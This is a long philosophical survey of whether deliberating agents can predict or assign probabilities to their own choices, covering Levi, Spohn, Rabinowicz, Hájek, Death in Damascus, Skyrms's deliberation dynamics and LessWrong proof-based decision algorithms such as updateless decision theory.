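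Jon Elster later suggested that something like perceptual salience determines which option an agent takes. The man takes the date that happens to catch the light, for example. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing, and he thinks it at least as plausible that people have a separate power to pick. But Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser defined choosing by the agent's preferences. If the light makes the man reach left without making him want the left date more, it causes his action without giving him a reason for it. His preferences are still symmetrical, so he is still picking.

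Computer programs do this routinely. Suppose a program goes through the list A, B, C, where A and B tie for best, and remembers the best option so far. If it replaces the remembered option only when it finds a better one, it takes A. If it replaces the remembered option whenever it finds one at least as good, it takes B. Both programs are maximisers with the same utilities and probabilities, so no deduction from their preferences could show that one takes A and the other takes B. But anyone who reads the line of code that compares two options can predict what each program will take, and an agent that knows this line in its own program can predict its own choice in the same way.

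The same is true of a program that breaks ties with a pseudo-random number, since anyone who knows the starting value it computes the number from can predict the result. If the program uses a physically random coin toss instead, nobody can predict the result from the program alone. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from tossing a coin, acting on a hunch and acting on brute desire. The distinction is useful here because an agent can break a tie in a perfectly predictable way without tossing a coin.

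A prediction is also easy to overturn when the best options tie. If A and B are each worth 10 and the sponsor pays one cent for defying the prediction, an agent that predicts A will take B to get 10.01.

### When no inferior option remains open

An agent that knows what its options are worth and is certain that it will take the best is also certain, before acting, that it won't take anything worse. Carl Ginet in 1962, Frederic Schick in 1979 and Isaac Levi from the 1980s each defended some version of the view that an agent can't be certain in this way about an act while still deciding whether to do it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), calls this view the weak thesis, on which an agent making a choice does not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing among. Some versions rule out certainty or belief about the choice, and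 others rule out knowledge of it.

Schick (1988), in *Self-knowledge, uncertainty, and choice*, a reprint of his 1979 paper, asks when we can choose at all or see any point in choosing. He begins with the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who imagined history as a book already written and held that we cannot choose what we do in such a world. The weak thesis is a more limited claim, on which such a book may exist but an agent that has read the page about its own decision is no longer deciding.

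Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a more careful version. While deliberating, an agent may be certain that it will take one or another of its options, but it must regard each as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing it is certain of rules that option out. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, quotes Levi's example of Sam, who is certain that he will not hand over his wallet. Levi says that handing it over is not possible as far as Sam is concerned.

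Levi's argument about rationality then goes as follows:

1. An option is open to an agent only if the agent is not certain that it won't take it.
2. An agent that knows which options are best, and is certain that it will take one of them, is certain that it won't take any other.
3. So only the best options are open to this agent.
4. The rule "take a best option" therefore permits everything that is open to it and excludes nothing.

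If A is worth 10 and B is worth 5, only A is open, and the agent in effect has no choice. If A and B tie at 10 and C is worth 5, both A and B are open, and the rule permits both. Levi sees no contradiction here. An agent could regard itself as having only one option, and a rule that excludes nothing is still a consistent rule. But he takes it for granted that principles of rational choice should at least sometimes reduce the available options to a smaller set, and he calls the result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". So he denies that an agent may assume its own rationality while it deliberates. (He has a separate argument, from betting, that an agent with any act credences at all would be forced into this certainty.)

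We can use principles of rationality to predict what someone will do, or to criticise and correct our own decisions. In *Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice* (1993), Levi argues that principles meant for self-criticism cannot also be laws for prediction. In a note, he imagines "rational angels" who satisfy the principles completely. They would be automata with no use for self-criticism, and the principles would explain everything they did. Levi thus accepts that an angel's choice can be deduced from its preferences, but he thinks that someone using the principles to correct herself cannot assume she is an angel.

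### Whether the knowledge comes before the decision

One objection is that being certain you won't do something is different from being unable to do it. Baker reports David Hunt's complaint that arguments like Levi's require a rational agent to reason like a fatalist, from "I will take the $10" to "I can't avoid taking the $10". Levi can answer that he isn't denying the ability. On Rabinowicz's account of Levi's view, Sam may still believe he has the power to hand over the wallet, but paying is not an option in the sense that matters for his deliberation. The conclusion then depends heavily on Levi's definition of an option. If an option is anything the agent has the power to do, the $5 note is an option for the maximiser, and the rule excludes it.

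Rabinowicz, citing Erik Carlson, suggests a less controversial definition, on which an act stops being an option if the agent believes it wouldn't do it even after serious thought. In ordinary cases this helps. For example, moving to Peru remains an option for a person who is sure she won't move only because she is sure she will never consider it. But the definition doesn't help the maximiser, which knows it would reject the $5 after any amount of thought.

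A better reply is that the agent can be certain it will take a best option without knowing which option is best. To find out, it has to work out the expected utilities and compare them, which is all that deliberation consists of for a maximiser. Until it has finished, both notes are serious possibilities. When it has finished, it knows that it will take the $10, but by then it has also decided to. The rule did exclude something, because it reduced the agent's list from two notes to one. It excludes nothing only when the agent applies it again to the shorter list.

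Levi's account of rationality leaves little room for this interval. In a passage that Champagne quotes, Levi treats a failure to believe the logical consequences of one's beliefs as excusable when it results from limited memory or computing power, so it is still a failure to live up to a commitment. An agent that fully met the commitment would believe that it will take the $10 as soon as it believed the premises, so it would never be certain of its rationality and still uncertain of its choice. The reply about timing applies to agents that need time to calculate, which include every person and every program that actually runs.

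Baker draws a related distinction between two kinds of knowledge of what I will do. It is deliberative if I base it on my conclusion about what to do, and non-deliberative if I base it on anything else, such as a brain scan, an oracle or my past behaviour. Deliberative knowledge doesn't threaten deliberation, because it depends on deliberation, and Baker thinks Levi could probably agree. But if an oracle I know to be infallible says that I will mow the lawn, Baker thinks it would be irrational for me to keep deliberating about whether to. He infers that no perfectly rational agent could be omniscient, since it would be certain of all its future acts without having deliberated about any of them. This is a problem for philosophers such as Michael Smith, who explains what a person has most reason to do in terms of what a perfectly rational and omniscient version of that person would do or advise.

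Baker admits that the oracle case rests at first on an intuition that further deliberation would be pointless. Whether it would be pointless depends on where the agent's certainty comes from. Suppose an agent has faced the same two notes 10,000 times, compared them each time, and always taken the $10. It is now sure that it will take the $10 again. If it therefore skips the comparison, its record becomes weaker evidence, because every earlier choice included a comparison. The agent can be sure of the result and still have to do the calculation that the result depends on. Baker accepts Carlson's similar point that someone can believe on outside evidence that she will do something and also believe that her deliberation will cause her to do it. Baker still finds it unclear how such deliberation could be rational, since she would know its conclusion from the start.

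Most people are not certain that they will do what is best. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that a strict ban on predicting one's own choices goes too far, because imperfect agents have to manage themselves. We may know that we tend to procrastinate, lose our tempers or judge badly in certain situations. One of Baker's examples is an author who knows that he won't finish a paper without a deadline. He can treat that prediction as a reason to ask for a deadline, and still deliberate about whether to finish without one, since this time he might have the resolve. Baker therefore restricts his own claim to cases of certainty, and allows that a person may know, with some room for error, what she will do and still deliberate about it.

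### Common knowledge of rationality in games

Game theorists often assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge. This means that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the idea with students who each know that their instructor will be late. At first, each may think that only she knows. When one of them says it openly, it becomes common knowledge.

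B. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce each showed in 1984 that if rationality is common knowledge, players use only strategies that survive iterated deletion, as Dekel and Gul report in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*. The procedure removes the options that no rational player would take, then those that no rational player would take once the first are gone, and so on. In the following game, Ann and Bob choose at the same time, and each cell gives Ann's payoff and then Bob's.

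| | Bob takes Left | Bob takes Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes Top | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Ann takes Middle | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |
| Ann takes Bottom | 1, 0 | 1, 5 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann gets more from Middle than from Bottom, so we can rule out Bottom. Bob then gets more from Left whether Ann takes Top or Middle, so we can rule out Right. When Bob plays Left, Ann gets 10 from Top and 5 from Middle, so the players end at Top and Left.

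If rationality is common knowledge, Ann knows that she is rational. Once she has worked through the table, she knows that she won't take Middle or Bottom, although she is supposed to be choosing among all three options. On Levi's view, she can't be certain of that and still be deliberating, so game theory would have to give up the assumption of common knowledge.

Schick proposed a repair in 2000, and Rabinowicz develops it. Ann has to predict Bob, so she needs to believe that Bob is rational. Bob has to predict her, so she also needs to believe that Bob believes she is rational. From those two beliefs, she can deduce that Bob will take Left. She then compares 10 with 5 and takes Top. She never uses the premise that she herself is rational.

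Rabinowicz calls the replacement mutual belief in rationality. It holds when every sentence in an infinite list is true. The first sentence is that each player believes every other player to be rational, and each later sentence is that every player believes the one before it. ("Mutual" usually means only that each player knows or believes the thing in question.) Schick's own version, reciprocal belief, is slightly weaker because it leaves out what players believe about their own beliefs. The two are equivalent if anyone who believes something also believes that she believes it.

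The repair works only if we replace knowledge with belief. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if Ann knew that Bob knew she was rational, she could infer that she was rational. If she merely believes that Bob believes it, she can leave open whether he is right. She must then rely on Bob's opinion of her without sharing or rejecting it, which is strange. If the reply about timing is correct, she doesn't need to, because she can't learn that she will take Top until she finishes the reasoning that leads her to take it.

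Games with several moves are harder to repair, because a player may have to predict its own later choices. Rabinowicz gives an example with two players, X and Y. X can go down, which ends the game with 9 for each player, or up, which gives Y a move. If Y goes down, both get 0. If Y goes up, X moves again, and each player gets 0 if X goes down or 10 if X goes up. X should start by going up only if it expects to go up again at the end. Suppose X is sure that Y will go up, and gives itself a probability p of going up at the end. Going up at the start is then worth 10p, which is better than the safe 9 only if p is more than 0.9.

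Schick held that we can't predict our future choices either, if we already see them as open to us. Rabinowicz replies that, if so, X could not work out its first move. Levi avoids this problem by applying his thesis only to the choice an agent is making now, so X can predict its last move as it would someone else's. He also concludes that a game played move by move is not equivalent to one in which each player picks a complete plan at the start, because X's later moves are not yet options for it then. Theorists often treat the two games as equivalent.

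Levi also thinks Rabinowicz is too relaxed about what game theory would lose. In 1987, Robert Aumann argued that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium, in which their choices can depend on related signals and no player expects to gain by departing from the choice its signal recommends. His argument assumed common knowledge of rationality and common priors, meaning that players start with the same probabilities for every combination of their actions. Mutual belief can't replace common priors, which also give each player a probability for its own action. Rabinowicz concedes that he doesn't know whether Aumann's result could hold without common priors.

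## Whether a deliberating agent can assign a probability to its own act (from 1977)

An agent that isn't certain which note it will take might still think it 70% likely that it will take the $10. In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that while an agent is deciding, it has no probabilities at all for the options it is choosing among, and Levi came to agree. Rabinowicz calls this the strong thesis. The weak thesis rules out only probabilities of 0 and 1.

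The strong thesis still allows conditional probabilities, such as an 80% chance of taking an umbrella if it rains. Levi applies both the strong and weak theses only to the choice an agent is making now. But the strong thesis also affects credences about things other than acts. In an example from Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), quoted in Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019), a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he were 30% confident that she will worry, he would have to be 30% confident that he will go to Iraq. So if he has no credence about where he is going, he has none about whether she will worry.

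### Bets on one's own act

A common way to measure someone's confidence that an event will happen is to offer them bets on it. If a bet costs C and pays S when the event happens, and the agent is equally willing to buy or sell it, then C/S is the agent's betting rate for the event. Someone equally willing to buy or sell, for 45 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it rains has a betting rate and a credence of 0.45 for rain.

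Spohn argued that this method fails for the agent's own acts. Suppose option A is worth 0, option B is worth 5, and someone offers the agent a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 20. The agent should buy the bet and do A, because the profit of 10 is more than the 5 it would get from B. If the bet instead cost 1 and paid 2, the profit would be only 1, so the agent should refuse it and do B. The price is half the prize in both cases, so an agent with a betting rate for A would treat the two bets alike. But this agent considers only the profit, and would even pay 90 for a bet on A that pays 100. It therefore has no betting rate for A, and if credences are betting rates, it has no credence in A.

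Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find the same result in the work of Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by the gambles an agent would choose. They compare the available gambles to a bank of switches the agent can set freely. Its settings show how confident it is about the rest of the world. But a further gamble on the position of one of the switches only adds a bonus for setting it that way, so it can't be used to measure what the agent expects.

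Rabinowicz finds a gap in Spohn's argument. The agent buys the bet because it is sure that it will then do A, but buying a bet on A is not the same as deciding to do A. The agent can be sure that it will do A only if it is certain that it will maximise. The weak thesis forbids that certainty, so Spohn would have to deny the weak thesis to defend the strong one.

Rabinowicz then repairs the argument. Suppose the agent's credence in A is 0.1 when nobody is offering a bet. If someone offers one with a profit of 10, the agent expects that it will probably buy the bet and do A, so its credence rises to, say, 0.9. The offer changes the credence it was supposed to measure. But this also happens with future acts, since a large bet on whether I will go to a party next week gives me a reason to go. Stipulating that I forget the bet as soon as I have made it doesn't help if I choose the act and the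 bet at the same moment.

Rabinowicz therefore accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options. He concludes that credences are not always betting rates, rather than that act credences don't exist. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, likewise holds that these credences are hard to measure but not incoherent. This seems right, because a quantity can exist even if measuring it changes it, as when a hot thermometer warms a small cup of water and so gives a false reading of its original temperature.

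Rabinowicz also describes a way to measure an act credence in principle. The agent promises to take either side of a bet on A at a fixed price, and the other party decides whether the agent buys or sells. Suppose the bet pays 10 and the agent's credence in A is 0.3. At a price of 3, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. Buying at 4 has an expected value of −1, and so does selling at 2. An agent that judges the promise by its worst expected value will accept only the price of 3, which reveals its credence of 0.3. As long as the agent has no idea which side it will take, the promise gives it no motive for or against A. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare. Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty would also require the agent to refuse the promise.

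### Levi's argument from combined options

Levi's betting argument avoids the gap in Spohn's because the agent chooses the bet and the act together. Suppose the agent is choosing between the $5 and the $10, and someone offers it a bet that costs x and pays $1 if the agent takes the $10. The agent then has four options, since it can take either amount with or without the bet.

| | Buy the bet | Refuse the bet |
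|---|---|---|
| Take the $10 | 11 − x | 10 |
| Take the $5 | 5 − x | 5 |

At any price below $1, the agent does best by buying the bet and taking the $10, and at exactly $1 it loses nothing by doing so. Its betting rate for taking the $10 is therefore 1. If credences are betting rates, the agent is certain that it will take the $10, so by the weak thesis the rule "take a best option" again rules out no options. To avoid this result, Levi denies that the agent has credences about its own acts.

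Rabinowicz objects that the agent's willingness to buy the bet and take the $10 doesn't show that the agent would buy the bet considered on its own. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he isn't sure he will change lanes. Similarly, an agent that isn't certain it will take the $10 shouldn't pay a full dollar for the bet.

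Levi answered in 2007 that this doubt cannot arise. If the agent controls both the bet and the act, buying the bet and taking the $10 is one of its options, and it should be certain that it will carry out that option if it chooses to. An agent that controls the bet but can only guess which note it will take isn't deliberating about the notes, so the strong thesis doesn't apply to it.

Rabinowicz had also objected that with two equally good options, Levi's argument would give each a probability of 1. Levi replied that only a bet on "one or other of the best options" has a betting rate of 1, and that a tie leaves the rate for each option undetermined.

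Levi's answer is fair for the case he describes, but the case doesn't support much. The agent will pay almost a dollar because it can make the bet pay off and would like to take the $10 anyway. The price measures what the agent prefers and controls, and we need a further reason to treat it as a measure of what the agent expects. Levi says he always meant his argument to assume that credences are betting rates. He allows that a deliberating agent could coherently assign probabilities to its options as long as it doesn't use them to calculate expected values, though he thinks such probabilities would be a "useless epiphenomenon".

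### Whether act credences have a use

Spohn also argued more directly that there is no sense in giving a decision maker probabilities for its own acts, because it picks the act it likes best, however probable that act is. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. But he thinks we can avoid it just by keeping an act's probability out of the calculation of its expected utility, without abolishing the probability.

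Rabinowicz asks why an agent should discard a credence that does no harm. Someone who has good evidence on Monday that she is 80% likely to accept a job on Friday will still have that evidence on Friday. Starting to deliberate gives her no evidence against that estimate. The credence may also save her time, because she needn't think hard about an unattractive option she is unlikely to take.

He gives another use in a note. An absent-minded driver passes two identical exits and can't tell, at either one, whether he has already passed the other. To decide whether to drive on, he needs to estimate what he would do at the next exit. But he will have the same beliefs and preferences there and reason the same way, so his estimate also applies to what he is about to do now.

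Spohn replied that some of these uses belong to a theory of how people deliberate, and that decision theory is not such a theory. This division is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a deliberating agent has no credences about its own acts.

Hájek answers the arguments for the strong thesis under four headings: agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory. He also objects to the gaps it would leave in an agent's beliefs. Liu and Price quote several of his cases:

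- In the morning you are 50% confident that you will order red wine at dinner. Your credence vanishes when you start to deliberate and comes back when you have decided. Bayesians hold that credences should change only in response to evidence, by a rule called conditionalization, and neither of these changes follows the rule.
- A principle called Reflection says that your credence now should equal the credence you expect to have later. If you know that you will be deliberating about the wine at 7 p.m. and will have no credence then, the principle leaves you without one now.
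- You know a great deal about somebody's decision and have a credence about what they will choose. You then discover that the person is you, and the credence has to go.
- You usually have better evidence about your choice than onlookers do, since you can also observe your own will. It would be odd if they could have a credence and you couldn't.

Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, and she has no new figure yet. Her credence also disappears and comes back without conditionalization. They admit that she might keep the 75% in mind as a provisional figure, and that we could choose to call it a credence. Marple's case therefore shows that gaps are tolerable, but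 not that deliberating agents must have them.

### Predicting an act and making up one's mind

Joyce keeps act credences mainly because he thinks they are part of an intention. He separates an act from the decision to perform it. On his account, which Liu and Price quote, a belief about what one will decide can be self-fulfilling. Suppose that becoming sure she will decide on the $10 makes Ann decide on it, and that the same is true of the $5. She can then believe that she will decide on either note and have good evidence for that belief. As she compares the notes, she becomes more confident that she will decide on the better one, and when she is certain, she has decided. Joyce infers that while she is deliberating, she may ignore any other evidence about what she is likely to do.

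Liu and Price think this is the strong thesis in different words. Both sides agree that Ann's intention gets stronger as she deliberates and doesn't depend on evidence about her habits. Joyce calls it a belief, and Ramsey's followers don't. Liu and Price trace what the two sides share to a feature of the mind that philosophers call transparency. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I look out of the window instead of examining my mind. Richard Moran argued in 2001 that intention works the same way. If I am still deciding and someone asks what I am going to do, I consider the reasons for each option.

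Liu and Price give the example of a bed and breakfast owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by ordering and the second by making a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts, she asks sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. While he is deciding, he can't treat the second question as separate from the first. A phone in his pocket might forecast his order from his past breakfasts, but the phone isn't responsible for the order. Liu and Price conclude that deliberating about an act rules out a credence in it based on evidence about oneself, but allows one based on a tentative decision.

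But the guest can read the forecast on his phone, and he still remembers it when the owner asks for his order. Transparency explains why he would be wrong to treat the forecast as an answer to her question, but not why he can't also believe it.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek's examples, such as wine, are too easy. Following Berislav Marušić, she imagines deciding whether to run a marathon when she has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run, but if she believes she will succeed, she is ignoring the evidence. She compares this with a race that admits runners by lottery, in which she has a 30% chance of a place. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both outcomes. But she can't decide to win the lottery, whereas training is up to her, and it would be a mistake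 to think about the two in the same way.

She concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. She can tell from her record that training will be hard, so she should plan for that, much as someone giving up smoking should find support first. She also suggests that she may be more confident of finishing her training than her record justifies, or may treat the record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. This is less convincing, because her earlier resolutions were also up to her, and she kept three in ten of them.

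In *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026), Hieronymi argues that examples of weak-willed people have misled this debate. She looks instead at people who predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. An opponent will say that such people are certain only because they have already decided. To answer this, she imagines that your best friend, who knows you very well, predicts that you will adopt a child, and that you believe her completely. You haven't decided yet, because you don't yet see how the reasons add up. As you work through them and see that they favour adopting, you don't need to put your friend's prediction out of your mind, and it only looks better supported.

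Hieronymi explains this by distinguishing what is certain from what your decisions cannot affect. If you have a 30% chance of developing an incurable disease whatever you do, the outcome is uncertain, but deliberating about whether to develop it is pointless. The adoption is certain, but it will happen only because you decide on it. This is a good answer to Baker, who thought it irrational to keep deliberating about mowing the lawn after an infallible oracle has said that you will. If you will mow the lawn because you decide to, you still have a decision to make. Hieronymi's case also counts against the weak thesis, since you are certain of the adoption while you deliberate about it.

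Hieronymi agrees that a prediction can't take the place of a decision. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* describes a friend who expects to gamble away a windfall. He agrees that he should spend it on something better, but says that he is simply predicting what he will do. The paper faults him for speculating about his conduct as if it weren't his to decide. Hieronymi thinks that such a person is in bad faith if he pretends that the prediction settles the matter, but that people can also reason badly from a prediction without pretending this. She takes from Stephen White the example of Pierre, who knows that he can't keep a secret. His reasoning is acceptable if he reveals it now because he would otherwise blurt it out later and do more damage. But he reasons badly from the same prediction if he reveals the secret now to impress some popular people, on the grounds that he would have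 told someone eventually.

### Options with probability zero

If an agent is certain it will take the $10, its evidential expected utility for taking the $5 is undefined, because the usual ratio, P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a), is 0/0 when a is taking the $5. If the strong thesis is true, P(a) doesn't exist, so the ratio can't be computed.

Spohn suggested one solution, which is to let an agent have conditional probabilities without assigning credences to its own acts. I can be 95% confident that the $5 note will buy me a coffee if I take it, without any view about how likely I am to take it. Ramsey thought of conditional belief in this way, and Hájek has also argued for treating conditional probability as basic. Rabinowicz adds that the agent's credences should be consistent, meaning that one could fill in the missing act credences so that each conditional probability equals the usual ratio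 of unconditional probabilities.

This works when the act credences are missing, but less well when one of them is 0. Rabinowicz suggests that the ratio rule should then apply only to conditions with a probability above 0. If an agent is certain it will take the $10, the rule therefore doesn't constrain what it expects to happen if it takes the $5. It could expect the note to burst into flames without contradicting any of its unconditional probabilities. Its conditional beliefs must come from another source, such as knowledge of how banknotes behave, unless it keeps every option's probability above 0 by occasionally choosing at random.

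Levi points out that an act credence can also enter the evidential calculation unnoticed. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem knows how likely each choice is given the prediction: it takes one box 99% of the time if the predictor foresaw that, and 1% of the time if the predictor foresaw both boxes. To reverse this and find how likely the million is given that it takes one box, the agent also needs a probability q that the predictor foresaw one box:

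P(million | one box) = 0.99q / (0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)).

If q is 0.5, the answer is 0.99, as in the usual version of the problem. If q is 1 in 100,000, the answer is about 0.001. One box is then worth about $989 and both boxes about $1,000, so the agent should take both. But q also fixes the agent's act credence, since P(one box) is 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). Levi concludes that if agents have no act credences, this is not a proper decision problem.

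### Death in Damascus

Causal decision theory doesn't condition on the act. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives its formula as

U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(a, K),

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. There is no division by P(a), so an act with probability 0 causes no trouble. But the agent's act credences may affect P(K), and then they can change which act is best.

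Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard example in 1978. A man in Damascus knows that Death will be waiting for him tomorrow either there or in Aleppo. Death predicts people's movements very reliably and has already chosen the city. Surviving is worth 10 to the man and dying 0. Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. Since he trusts the prediction, p is also his credence that Death will be in Aleppo. Going there saves him only if Death is in Damascus, so going has an expected value of 10(1 − p) and staying has an expected value of 10p.

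| p | Aleppo | Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

Whichever city he leans towards, the other looks better. The only point at which he has no reason to change his mind is p = 0.5. If the journey to Aleppo lowers his payoff by 1, that point moves to p = 0.45, where 10(1 − p) − 1 = 10p.

An evidential reasoner doesn't have this difficulty. If Death's predictions are perfect, the man dies in whichever city he chooses. The two cities are therefore equally good unless the journey costs something, in which case he should stay in Damascus, whatever p is.

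So a causal reasoner can use his credence about his own act. The man isn't committing the fallacy that Joyce warned about, because he treats his being likely to go to Aleppo as evidence about where Death is, not as a reason for or against going. A defender of the strong thesis has to say that the man has no credence about where Death is, and so can't calculate the causal value of either city. Levi could again say that this is not a proper decision problem, but the man still has to choose a city.

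Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, proposed in 1983 that an agent should make only ratifiable decisions. A decision is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally made it, no other act has a higher expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has decided on one box should expect the million to be there and would get $1,000 more by taking both, so only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable. In Damascus, neither choice of city is ratifiable. If Death can foresee that the man will toss a fair coin but not how it will land, tossing the coin is ratifiable, because each city is then worth 5. If going to Aleppo lowers his utility by 1, he needs a coin that sends him there 45% of the time.

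Jeffrey's test depends on the difference between deciding and acting. To work out what staying in Damascus is worth after deciding to go to Aleppo, an evidential reasoner has to condition on making that decision and then staying. If he is certain that he will carry out his decision, that combination has probability 0 and the ratio defining the conditional probability is again undefined, so he has to allow some chance that he won't do what he decided.

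Brian Skyrms, in a book of 1990, treated deliberation as a process in which the agent repeatedly revises its act credences. The man works out what each city is worth at his current p, shifts some credence towards the better one, revises his opinion about where Death is, and starts again. One of Skyrms's rules first finds the average value of the options, weighted by the current credences. An option's excess is the amount by which its value exceeds this average, or 0 if it doesn't. Then

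new credence = (k × old credence + excess) / (k + total excess),

where a larger k makes the agent more cautious. At p = 0.8, Aleppo is worth 2 and Damascus 8, so the average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, and Damascus has an excess of 4.8. With k = 10, the new p is 8/14.8, or about 0.54. The next two rounds give 0.52 and 0.51, and p approaches 0.5. With k = 1, p drops to 0.14, jumps to 0.88, and ends up swinging between about 0.11 and 0.89 for ever.

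Liu and Price think that even Ramsey could accept these credences, because each one follows from a tentative intention the agent has already formed. The strong thesis would then apply only within each round, while the agent is revising its intention.

When p reaches 0.5, the man still hasn't chosen a city because the two options tie, so he has to pick one. If he picks Aleppo and then considers what he has picked, p rises towards 1 and Damascus looks better again. He will get to Aleppo only if he leaves without reconsidering.

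## Programs that choose by proving what follows from each action (from 2009)

An agent doesn't need act credences if it can prove how much utility each option would yield. In 2009 and 2010, three contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, worked out how such an agent could choose. Wei Dai proposed a general scheme, Vladimir Slepnev wrote a specific algorithm, and Vladimir Nesov explained in what sense a program can control anything when its output is already determined. Slepnev's agent is a deterministic program that has its own source code and the code of its world. Even so, if its formal system S is consistent, the agent can't prove what it will do until its search is almost over, if it can prove it at all.

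### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, considers an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code and an input X containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm compares two possible outputs, Y and Z, by working out what would follow from returning each. If it returns Y instead of Z, any program that calls it with input X will receive Y and may then run differently. For purely logical reasons, the choice also makes a difference to any program that calls a different subroutine, if that subroutine always gives the same output as the algorithm or always gives the first digit of its output.

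Dai treats the physical universe as another program, one that contains the agent's algorithm. The agent may not know which program its universe is, so it has a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they could run. For each possible output, a "mathematical intuition" subroutine estimates how likely each of those ways is, and the agent returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai doesn't say how the subroutine works, because how to handle uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem.

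The agent never revises the probabilities of the candidate programs when it receives its input, and the scheme later became known as updateless decision theory. Dai illustrates it with counterfactual mugging, which Nesov had posed earlier that year. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it compares $0 with $100 and refuses. Dai's agent still considers both outcomes of the toss. Being willing to pay leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so it pays.

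*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally sets out a revised version in which the agent first finds the best complete rule for turning inputs into outputs, then applies that rule to the input it has received. The difference doesn't matter for Slepnev's agent, which has no input.

### A world program with the agent inside it

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, keeps a single world program and replaces the intuition subroutine with proofs. The program world() takes no input and returns a utility. It calls agent(), which returns a number that stands for an action. The agent has the source code of both programs. If 1 stands for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both boxes, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

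```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    transparent = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + transparent
```

The first call to agent() is the predictor's and the second is the agent's actual choice.

In an ordinary control problem, the outcome depends on a variable, such as the position of a valve, and the task is to find the best setting. But world() has no such variable. Replacing each call to agent() with the agent's code gives a fixed program with one output. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) asks what the agent's decision is for if that output is already determined.

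A simpler method is to replace both calls to agent() with 1, then both with 2, and run the program each time. A reader suggested this to Slepnev, who agreed that his own method adds little when all the calls are visible. The simpler method fails in Nesov's next example, where the predictor instead calls agent2(), a program with different code that always returns the same output as agent(). If we replace only the visible call to agent(), the contents of the opaque box stay the same, and taking both boxes appears to pay $1,000 more. A causal decision theorist reasons this way. An agent that follows this reasoning returns 2, so agent2() also returns 2 and the opaque box is empty.

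Nesov concludes that the statement of a problem shouldn't mark any part of the world as the variable, and that the agent should work out for itself what depends on its action. In the discussion of a later post, *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev (2012) adds that there are many ways to rewrite a world program as a function of the agent. One version might leave out the agent and just repeat the original code, while another might include one copy of the agent but omit an equivalent copy.

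Nesov answers that the agent may be unable to work out what world() returns, even though the output is determined. The agent usually can't prove a statement such as "agent()==1" either, but it can make the statement true by returning 1. If it has proved "agent()==1 implies world()==1000000" and then returns 1, world() returns 1,000,000. Nesov calls this ambient control, because the agent can affect any part of the world whose behaviour depends logically on its decision, wherever that part is.

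Control in this sense doesn't change anything, since world() has only one output. The implication in Newcomb's problem also holds in reverse, because "world()==1000000" implies "agent()==1". The two programs differ in that only agent() computes its output by comparing what follows from several possible outputs. Some philosophers would deny that this gives the agent a real choice.

The way a program computes its output also matters to the agent. If the agent takes one box, world() returns the same number as a program containing only "return 1000000". The agent can prove from the code of world() that taking one box pays more than taking two, but it can prove from the shorter program only that every action pays $1,000,000. Slepnev accepts that two programs with the same output can therefore be different decision problems.

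### Slepnev's algorithm

The agent does the following:

1. It goes through every text up to a fixed length and keeps the valid proofs in S of sentences of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", where A is an action and U is a number.
2. It finds the largest U in the sentences it has proved.
3. It returns the A from that sentence.

The search always ends because there are finitely many texts up to a given length. The agent never runs its own code, so it avoids the endless regress of a program that simulates itself. Slepnev suggests that the agent return a random action or zero if it finds no proofs of the right form.

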